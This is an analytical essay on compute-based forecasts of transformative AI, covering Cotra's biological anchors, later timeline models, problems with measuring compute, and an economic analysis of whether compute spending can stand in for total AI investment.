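# Compute as a Proxy for Total Investment in AI: A Defense of Compute-Based Forecasts

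## How forecasts based on compute work

A compute-centric forecast estimates when an AI capability will arrive by working out when developers will have enough computing power to train a system with it. The capability is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The approach is several decades old. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and expected human-level AI in 2010; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar calculations in about 2000, and both arrived at dates in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recounts this history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and thinks these early predictions have held up well compared with what most of the forecasters' contemporaries would have said.

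### Compute, FLOP and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some writers instead measure compute in dollars, as the cost of buying or renting the chips. The two measures diverge over time because a dollar buys more FLOP as chips improve, so it matters which one a forecast uses.

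An AI company uses its chips for research and for serving users, such as by answering their chatbot questions. Research compute consists of training compute, which is used to train one finished model, and experiment compute, which is used for trial runs, tests of new methods, and models the company never releases. The older forecasts track only the training compute of the largest single run, on the reasoning that it limits how capable the best model can be.

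Algorithmic progress is the development of methods that reach the same performance with less training compute. Forecasters account for it by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms have improved since a base year. For example, if one FLOP with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 methods, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP equals 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

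### The biological anchors model

Most current compute-based forecasts descend from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a single AI project could afford the compute to train a transformative model. She estimated how many FLOP this training would require with 2020 algorithms, then projected how much new ideas would lower that requirement each year and how much the largest training run would grow as chips got cheaper and companies spent more. The forecast date is the year in which the largest training run reaches the requirement.

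The requirement was by far the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. That question can sensibly be read in several ways, so she used six readings (the "anchors") and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists them as follows.

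| Anchor | What it measures | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with roughly the brain's processing power that learns from quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with that processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
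| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the chance that every anchor is far too low.

For the three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, Cotra used a formula:

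training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, and its constants come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller training runs. H is the length of one example, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. For predicting the next word of a text, H is about a second. If the model has to learn skills whose results only show over years, H might be years too. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the median requirement is 100,000 times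 as high for the long horizon as for the short one.

She extrapolated trends for the other two factors. In her forecast, algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off once it falls by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

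The compute requirement is a probability distribution, so the forecast is too. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the largest training run affordable by then would use enough compute to meet the requirement. Cotra put this at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050.

### A worked example

A simple example with a single requirement and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a transformative model would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of year 0, and the largest run that year uses 10²⁴ FLOP, a millionth of that. Suppose also that spending on the largest run doubles every year, the number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every two years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two years.

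| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

The lines cross in year 10. Effective compute is a quicker way to get the same date. It grows fourfold a year, so in ten years it grows slightly more than a millionfold.

An error in a growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the requirement, which counts once. Making the requirement a hundred times larger delays the crossing by only a little over three years. If algorithms halve the requirement every year instead of every two years, the crossing comes in year 8. If spending stops growing after year 5 while chips and algorithms keep improving as before, it comes in year 15.

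### What later models changed

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms and chips improve at a set pace, regardless of how much is spent on them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy made both depend on research spending. He used equations from growth economics in which each improvement takes more research effort than the last, and he expected spending to rise as the value of AI became clear. In his model, AI also does part of the research before it can do all of it. In his shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he conservatively guessed that AI able to take over 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3. Davidson forecast the arrival of AGI, which he defined as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Using the same distribution of requirements as Cotra,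 he got a median date for AGI of 2043 from his model and 2053 from hers. Part of the ten-year difference comes from his higher ceiling on spending.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, derived the compute requirement from a scaling law for language models instead of from the brain. The law predicts how closely a model's text will resemble human text at a given level of compute. Epoch AI used it to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model from a human expert, and set the threshold at a model that could pass for an expert over roughly the length of a scientific paper. The result is a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating researchers word by word. The rest of the calculation follows Cotra's. For each year, it multiplies the dollars spent on the largest training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and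 by the gain from better algorithms, then checks whether the product exceeds the requirement. On the default settings, the median was 2029 and the 90th percentile was 2084. Epoch AI presented this as what extrapolation implies, not as its own considered view.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced the theoretical requirement with a trend in measured ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The forecasters extend that trend to the point where AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and infer how much effective compute this would take. They also treat better algorithms as the result of two separate inputs, research labor (both human and artificial) and the compute used for experiments.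 In the model, extra coders therefore help less and less once chips for experiments run short. The group's previous model had counted only labor, and adding experiment compute pushed the forecast date back by about a year.

This model has changed quickly since. By April, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), faster progress on coding tasks had moved the two lead forecasters' medians for full coding automation more than a year earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement for full automation in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it was unclear what time horizon would be enough. One is based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused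 most of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. They have not settled why the model underestimated the speed-up, but all of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

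### Where ideas, talent and data enter

All of these models measure a new idea by how many FLOP it saves. In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, the savings continue at a trend rate. In Davidson's model they come from research spending, and in the AI Futures Project's model they come from labor and experiments. This approach leaves out ideas that make possible something no amount of compute could have achieved with the old methods. Davidson explicitly limits his framework to improving and scaling up the current approach, and he assumes that some quantity of compute would have been enough even in 2020.

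The early forecasts were most wrong about algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's later data and projections. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the later figure was 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and the price of compute, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the later figure was 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimize for than a narrow benchmark, and she warned readers that she had spent the least time on this component. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030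 as the date for AGI. The framework therefore held up rather well, but estimating spending and compute prices correctly was not enough to get the date right.

Cotra's calculation and the Direct Approach have no separate term for talent; the trend for algorithms already includes whatever researchers contribute. In Davidson's model, spending pays for more researchers, but he cautions that newcomers may need years before they can contribute at the frontier, and that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. His definition of the requirement also implicitly includes some skilled labor, because it assumes that experts have two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute before they design the final run.

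The AI Futures Project's model has labor as an explicit input, and the clearest view of how it works with compute comes from a simplified version by Thomas Kwa, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa cut the 33 parameters to eight. His central equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

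S is the efficiency of algorithms, L the number of human researchers, f the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over and C the supply of compute. As f rises, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises their effective number. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute each contribute, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Kwa gave labor between 12% and 35% of the combined weight. In his sensitivity analysis, this choice hardly affected the forecast, because compute and AI-assisted labor both grow fast in the model. The result would not hold if one of them stalled.

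Forecasts based on compute model data in less detail than the other inputs. Cotra's formula includes the number and length of training examples, and the Direct Approach includes data as a variable in its scaling law. Both use data to calculate how much compute training takes, but neither accounts for whether anyone can obtain the data. Davidson acknowledges as a limitation that he models software and compute, but not data or the environments in which AI systems learn by trial and error. The AI Futures Project implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, guesses that modeling data properly would make the forecast dates a little later, at least if developers cannot fully rely on data that AI systems generate.

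Critics commonly object that counting compute leaves out other things that progress needs, such as skilled people, good data, new ideas and time. If any of these is scarce, they argue, the forecast AI may not arrive in the year that enough FLOP become affordable.

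## The argument that compute can stand for every input

Defenders of compute-centric forecasts can grant that talent, data, ideas and time all matter. Their answer is that a forecast does not need a separate term for each of them, because compute works as a proxy. Total investment in AI is hard to measure, so forecasters can track compute in its place as long as the two move together. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

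1. Forecasters can measure compute, and they mostly cannot measure the other inputs.
2. Spending on compute moves with spending on talent, data and experiments.
3. Compute can partly buy data and ideas.
4. More compute has kept yielding more capability.

Conclusion: compute is an adequate summary of all the inputs for the purpose of forecasting.

The argument depends most on Premise 2. If a company that doubles its spending on chips also doubles its payroll and its data budget, a graph of its compute spending has the same shape as a graph of its other spending. Premise 3 is a fallback for when one input runs short, since a company with plenty of chips could generate data or run more experiments. Premise 4 connects investment to results. Premise 1 is the reason to choose compute as the proxy. If all budgets moved in step, salaries would work just as well, and the only reason to prefer compute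 would be that it is easier to count.

### Who defends which premise

No single author has made the whole argument. OpenAI made the case for measurability in *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis of how much compute went into training well-known AI systems. It named algorithms, data and training compute as the drivers of progress, and wrote that algorithms and data are difficult to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also observed that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many domains, an early version of premise 4. But it never suggested that compute could stand in for the other inputs.

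In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated how easy each input is to quantify: high for compute, medium for data and algorithms, and low for talent. They were looking for an input governments could regulate, and their rating for compute is mainly about hardware, because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. They add that methods for measuring the compute behind a particular model are not yet fully standardized.

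Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) come closest to stating premise 2 directly, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model growth in METR's time horizon with compute as the only input to research. In an appendix they add human researchers, and point out that their original result still holds if compute and staff slow down together. They find this plausible because both are "driven by the same underlying investment process". They do not test this assumption, which covers staff but not data.

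Matthew Barnett makes the boldest claims for compute in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He argues that compute is the most important factor in AI progress and will probably remain so. He notes that systems such as AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 used amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980, and that researchers who hoped to find the right theory of intelligence repeatedly saw simple methods succeed once computing got cheap enough. He expects data to be less of a constraint than compute, and suggests that algorithmic progress may depend on hardware progress, though he calls this speculative. He also expects performance on broad sets of tasks to be fairly predictable from scale. Using this framework, he estimated a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

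Barnett's essay therefore supports premises 3 and 4. He does not argue that compute is easy to measure or that budgets move together, and he hardly needs to. If compute drives progress, a forecaster should track it even if it is hard to measure.

Some writers also treat compute as a proxy for the results of AI development, rather than its inputs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, because models trained with more compute do better on benchmarks. That could be true even if compute were a poor guide to what companies invest.

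### Three different claims about compute

Discussions of compute often confuse three claims: that compute is the input forecasters can measure, that it indicates the total effort going into AI, and that it is the main cause of progress. This is easy to do because each claim is a reason to plot the same graph. But any one can be true while the other two are false.

Compute is a poor proxy for the other inputs behind the Transformer, so those inputs have to be measured directly. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and most language models now use it. OpenAI estimated the training compute in the original paper at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Its estimate for Google's earlier translation system was almost 900 times as high. Judging the two projects' effort or importance by FLOP would have ranked the Transformer far too low. Sastry and colleagues credit the invention to human capital,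 because the researchers used about as much data and compute as others already had.

Compute can be an index of total effort without being measurable or a cause of progress. Suppose a company gives every researcher the same allowance of chips. Its compute rises and falls with its total effort, because each new hire brings another allowance. But the researchers' ideas produce nearly all of its progress, and would have done so with half the chips. If the company publishes its headcount but keeps its chip count secret, outsiders can measure its staff but not its compute.

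Suppose a developer keeps the same staff and budget for ten years while chips get cheaper. Its models improve only because the same money buys more FLOP, and it never publishes how much compute it uses. Compute causes its progress, but outsiders cannot measure that compute, and its growth does not reflect the developer's effort, which has not changed. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found a similar pattern in a series they built for the total computing capacity of the United States. Capacity grew almost entirely because the price of FLOP fell, while investment grew much more slowly.

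Compute should therefore be measured in dollars when it serves as an index of total effort, since salaries and data contracts are also measured in dollars. It should be measured in FLOP when the claim is that compute itself causes AI progress, because training depends on how much calculation the chips do, not on what they cost.

Barnett's case against very short timelines, for example, depends on the causal claim. In 2023 he estimated that the world's AI hardware was worth less than $75 billion and could perform at most about 10²² FLOP per second. He assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵. Even if someone suddenly found software as efficient as the brain, that hardware could run only about ten million human-equivalent workers, too few to transform the economy at once. This limit holds only if compute is a physical requirement rather than a mere index of effort.

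The proxy defense needs the measurement claim and the index claim. It does not need the causal claim while the relationship between compute and the other inputs holds steady, but without that claim it cannot predict the effect of changing compute alone, for instance by restricting chip exports. Past trends do not settle which claim is true. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, makes this point about plots of time horizon against training compute. Someone can draw a smooth line through the points without knowing whether compute, algorithms, data or the way evaluators ran the tests produced the change.

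### Counting the FLOP in a training run

OpenAI used two methods to estimate training compute. The preferred one was to count operations. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, a single image requires about 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions, which is 1.5 billion FLOP. Training roughly triples this, because the network also has to work backward from its errors to adjust its parameters. The developers used 1.2 million images and went through them 90 times:

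1.5 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method starts from the chips. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that they achieved 33% of their maximum speed. Two chips running for 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) at that rate give:

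2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two methods do not always agree this closely. For Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, the estimate from chip time was about 40% higher than the count of operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three, and only to within about a factor of ten for systems from before 2012.

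An error of this size matters little here because compute has grown so fast. OpenAI found that compute increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, a factor of three is about five months of growth. In the earlier example, where effective compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold error in the count would move the forecast by less than ten months.

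An error that changes over time is more serious because it distorts the growth rate. Suppose estimates are correct at first but only a third of the true value five years later, because developers have become more secretive. True growth of fourfold a year would then look like about 3.2-fold.

### What developers no longer publish

Estimating training compute by counting operations requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training data. Estimating it from chip time requires knowing the type and number of chips and the length of the run. Developers used to publish many of these details in their papers, but the largest developers now often withhold them.

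*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since only nine indicators stayed the same, but some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

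To disclose compute under the scoring rules that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces, a developer need only report FLOP to one significant figure and describe how it got the number. Many companies withhold even more basic facts. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero for information about the model itself. That category includes the model's size, which outsiders need in order to count operations.

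The gaps are therefore largest where forecasters most need data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* covers 62 systems, and 43 of them have a public estimate of training compute. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have one, but 19 of the 27 closed models do not. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and all seven are closed. The estimates that exist of closed models' size and data can also be unreliable. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) identifies only one source for such figures on large proprietary models, a website that publishes its own estimates, and uses it with a warning of "substantial uncertainty".

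Researchers have partly got around this by estimating how many chips a whole company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does so for five leading developers, using disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of data centers. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The interval for Google DeepMind was wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also disclosed their research and development spending on compute in their listing documents when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Epoch AI could compare that spending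 with the cost of their final training runs.

Company-wide compute figures may suit the proxy argument better than FLOP counts for single models, because they include the compute used for experiments. Experiments made up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and a measure of total investment should cover them. But company-wide figures also include the compute used to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024, so a forecaster who ignored the split would overstate the growth of research compute.

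### Which calculations belong in the count

Even a forecaster with access to a developer's full records would have to decide which compute to count. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains why this has become harder. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also use compute to generate artificial training data, train separate models that grade answers, and train small models to imitate large ones. The usual counts leave much of this out. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the artificial data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. DistilBERT, an early imitation model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it imitated with 3% of that model's training compute,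 but the larger model had to be trained first.

The FLOP that are counted also differ in value. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. Epoch AI guesses that this increased training compute by less than 10%, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered, which does not count as training.

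These problems make training FLOP a worse predictor of what one model can do. They matter less when dollars are used to measure a company's effort, because its spending on chips still includes the compute for grading models and artificial data.

### Whether staff, data and ideas are unmeasurable

Premise 1 also includes the claim that forecasters mostly cannot measure the other inputs, which is an exaggeration in the case of staff. Douglas and Verstyuk argue that the contribution of AI researchers "can be objectively estimated", and they estimate it from official American statistics on employment in computing occupations. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on the research compute and human labor of AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year.

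In Douglas and Verstyuk's data, compute is arguably the harder of the two to measure. They could estimate the country's total computing capacity but not the part that went to AI, so they assumed that AI's share stayed constant. They doubt this assumption, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

A headcount misses differences in ability, which is the main reason Sastry and colleagues rate talent as hard to quantify. Citation counts are an imperfect correction because they vary by field and favor older researchers. Rough measures of ability are still possible. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates the human capital behind computer vision papers, and its estimates helped predict the outcomes of papers held back for testing, including papers with only junior authors. The method depends on published papers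 with named authors, so it is less useful for a company that keeps its research private.

Data also has a natural unit, the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anyone who calculates a language model's training compute by counting operations must know the number of tokens, because it is one of the numbers multiplied. When developers keep training details secret, outsiders therefore usually can't find out either figure. Token counts do not measure the quality of data, just as FLOP counts do not measure how well a developer uses its compute.

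Premise 1 is most convincing for ideas. Ideas have no unit of their own, so researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a rate of about 3.5-fold a year this way, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate for ideas.

A more defensible premise 1 would be that compute is easier to measure than the other inputs over long periods and across many companies, and that errors in measuring it are usually small compared with its growth. Payroll would be a serious alternative if more companies published what they pay their researchers.

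### Looking where the light is

Forecasters who study compute because they have numbers for it may miss other causes of progress. The data they use offer some evidence of this problem. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. It left important results that needed little compute out of its trend and listed them in an appendix. These included the Transformer and the Adam optimizer, a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters. That was reasonable for a study of how large training runs had become, but a reader could easily mistake the graph for a history of what made AI better.

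*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that scale accounts for most of the improvement in the best models, but it has a similar gap. It leaves out ten reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

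The complaint refutes anyone who concludes that compute matters most because it is the easiest input to count, but the proxy defense does not rest on that inference. Its other premises are separate reasons to expect compute to be a good proxy for the other inputs, though any of them could be wrong. Forecasters can also add a less visible input and see whether the answer changes. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their model, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but the calculation assumes that staff keeps growing at its past rate, so it cannot show what a shortage of good researchers would do.

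## When spending on one input can stand for all spending

Premise 2, that spending on compute moves with spending on everything else, is a claim about how companies divide their budgets. Economists analyze such decisions with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. An AI developer's output could be a year's progress in its models, and its inputs could be compute, labor and data. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, which looks like this if we ignore a constant:

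Y = C^a × L^b × D^d

Y is output, C is compute in FLOP, L is the number of staff and D is the amount of data in tokens. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.5, then 1% more compute raises output by about 0.5% when staff and data stay the same.

### Constant cost shares

Suppose a FLOP costs r, a year of an employee's work costs w and a token of data costs p. One more FLOP adds aY/C to output, so one more dollar of compute adds aY/(rC). By the same reasoning, another dollar adds bY/(wL) if it goes to labor and dY/(pD) if it goes to data. If a dollar adds more in one place than in another, the developer can get the same output more cheaply by moving money. Costs are therefore lowest when all three are equal, which means that:

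rC / a = wL / b = pD / d

Here rC is total spending on compute, wL is the payroll and pD is the data budget. The developer divides its money in the ratio a : b : d, whatever the prices are, so the cost share of each input never changes. Total spending is a fixed multiple of compute spending:

total spending = compute spending × (a + b + d) / a

With exponents of 0.5 for compute, 0.3 for staff and 0.2 for data, a developer with $10 billion spends $5 billion on compute, $3 billion on staff and $2 billion on data. If the price of a FLOP halves, the developer still spends $5 billion on compute and gets twice as many FLOP. It has no reason to move money into or out of compute, because an additional FLOP costs half as much but is also worth half as much relative to additional staff or data. With these exponents, an outsider who knows only the compute budget can double it to get total spending in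 any year.

Economists often use this result in reverse to infer the exponents from budget shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, gives cognitive labor an exponent of 0.7 in research because labor accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to AI companies. They point out that even if a company fails to minimize its costs, its cost shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth.

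The rule only covers inputs that have a price and that the developer can buy more of. Text copied from the public web costs almost nothing, so its cost share is close to zero even though developers could hardly train language models without it. The same is true of ideas that other researchers publish. Developers can't buy calendar time. A developer's compute budget could therefore track its total budget perfectly even while one of these inputs was running out.

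A forecaster can also justify a single measure of investment without assuming the Cobb-Douglas form. John Hicks, in *Value and Capital* (1939), showed that economists can treat a collection of goods as one commodity as long as the goods' relative prices stay the same. If the relative prices of FLOP, staff and data never changed, a forecaster could combine them into one composite good called "AI inputs". Using a single number for labor relies on the same principle. Adding up star researchers and junior engineers is harmless if their relative pay is constant, but not if the stars' pay is rising much faster.

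Even at fixed prices, compute can fail as a proxy for the composite if the mix of inputs changes as budgets grow. Hicks gives the example of margarine, which people buy less of as they get richer, even at the same price. Similarly, a small AI developer might spend most of its money on staff who adapt other companies' models, then spend mostly on chips once it can afford to train its own. To rule this out, economists assume that a company with twice the budget buys twice as much of each input.

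### What happens when chips get cheaper

The relative prices of AI inputs have changed. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI (2026). Salaries have not fallen as the price of chip performance has. Hicks's condition therefore fails, and premise 2 depends on how developers respond to the change in prices.

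To allow for different responses, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in a 1961 paper whose history Biddle (2020) tells in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. With compute and labor as the only inputs, it is:

Y = (γ × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

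The number γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the developer replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. When σ is near 0, the developer needs the two in almost fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Growiec and Muck call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1, and they consider the distinction crucial for long-run growth.

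The cheapest mix again comes from making the last dollar equally productive on both inputs. For CES, this gives:

C / L = (γ / (1 − γ))^σ × (w / r)^σ

So if labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the developer uses about σ% more compute per employee. Multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into spending:

rC / wL = (γ / (1 − γ))^σ × (r / w)^(1 − σ)

The ratio of compute spending to payroll is proportional to the relative price of compute raised to the power 1 − σ. For a developer that initially splits its budget equally between compute and labor, the table shows what happens if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor.

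| σ | Compute per employee | Compute spending relative to payroll | Compute's new share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls to 32% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Does not change | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | Rises tenfold | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, each employee can use only a limited amount of additional compute, so as chips get cheaper, the developer keeps much of the savings and payroll becomes the larger part of its budget. When σ is 2, the developer replaces staff with cheaper compute so readily that compute becomes the larger part. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year and wages stay flat, the price of compute relative to wages falls tenfold in a little under six years.

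These shifts distort the proxy in opposite directions. Suppose compute spending grows tenfold over the same period. If σ is 0.5, total spending grows about 21-fold, so compute understates the growth of investment by about half. If σ is 2, total spending grows only 5.5-fold, so compute overstates it. The overstatement is limited because compute can't take up more than 100% of the budget. If its share starts at 50%, the proxy can overstate growth by at most a factor of two. When σ is below 1, the understatement has no such limit, because compute's share can keep shrinking toward zero. Inputs that compute cannot replace are therefore a bigger problem for the defense than inputs that it replaces easily.

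*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which models work done jointly by people and AI, treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a cheaper one. For a given amount of output, cheaper AI reduces the human labor required whenever σ is above 0, but it reduces the human share of the cost only if σ is above 1. If σ is between 0 and 1, a company could need fewer people for each project while spending a growing share of its money on them.

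A single σ is also a simplification when there are more than two inputs, since compute might be a fairly good substitute for researchers but a poor one for data. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) interprets scaling laws as production functions and finds that they do not have the CES form. The scaling laws imply that the main inputs to training a model are complements. So even if compute is a good substitute for staff, compute spending might not stand for spending on data.

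### Why FLOP and dollars give different answers

Suppose a developer doubles its spending on chips and on staff every year, and a dollar buys 49% more FLOP each year. After five years, its compute budget and its total budget are both 32 times as large, but the developer buys 235 times as many FLOP. Someone who used FLOP as a proxy for total spending would overstate the growth in spending more than sevenfold.

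The gap between the two measures is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly gain in performance per dollar, which compounds to a factor of 4.7 to 12.6 over five years. The gain comes from better chips rather than lower prices. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, but is roughly 200 times as powerful.

Total spending in dollars does not show how much research effort the money buys. To estimate this effort, Cunningham and colleagues split spending growth into growth in input prices and growth in input quantities. They treat the growth in quantities as growth in research effort, and calculate it by averaging the growth rates of the separate inputs, weighted by their cost shares.

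In the example above, the developer's FLOP grow 2.98-fold a year. If wages are flat, its staff doubles each year. With the budget split evenly between compute and staff, research effort grows by the geometric mean of the two rates, about 2.44-fold a year. Spending in dollars grows more slowly than that and FLOP grow faster, so neither gives the growth rate of research effort. Calculating that rate correctly requires dividing total spending by a price index for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing index is suitable, because compute prices fall so fast while wages do not.

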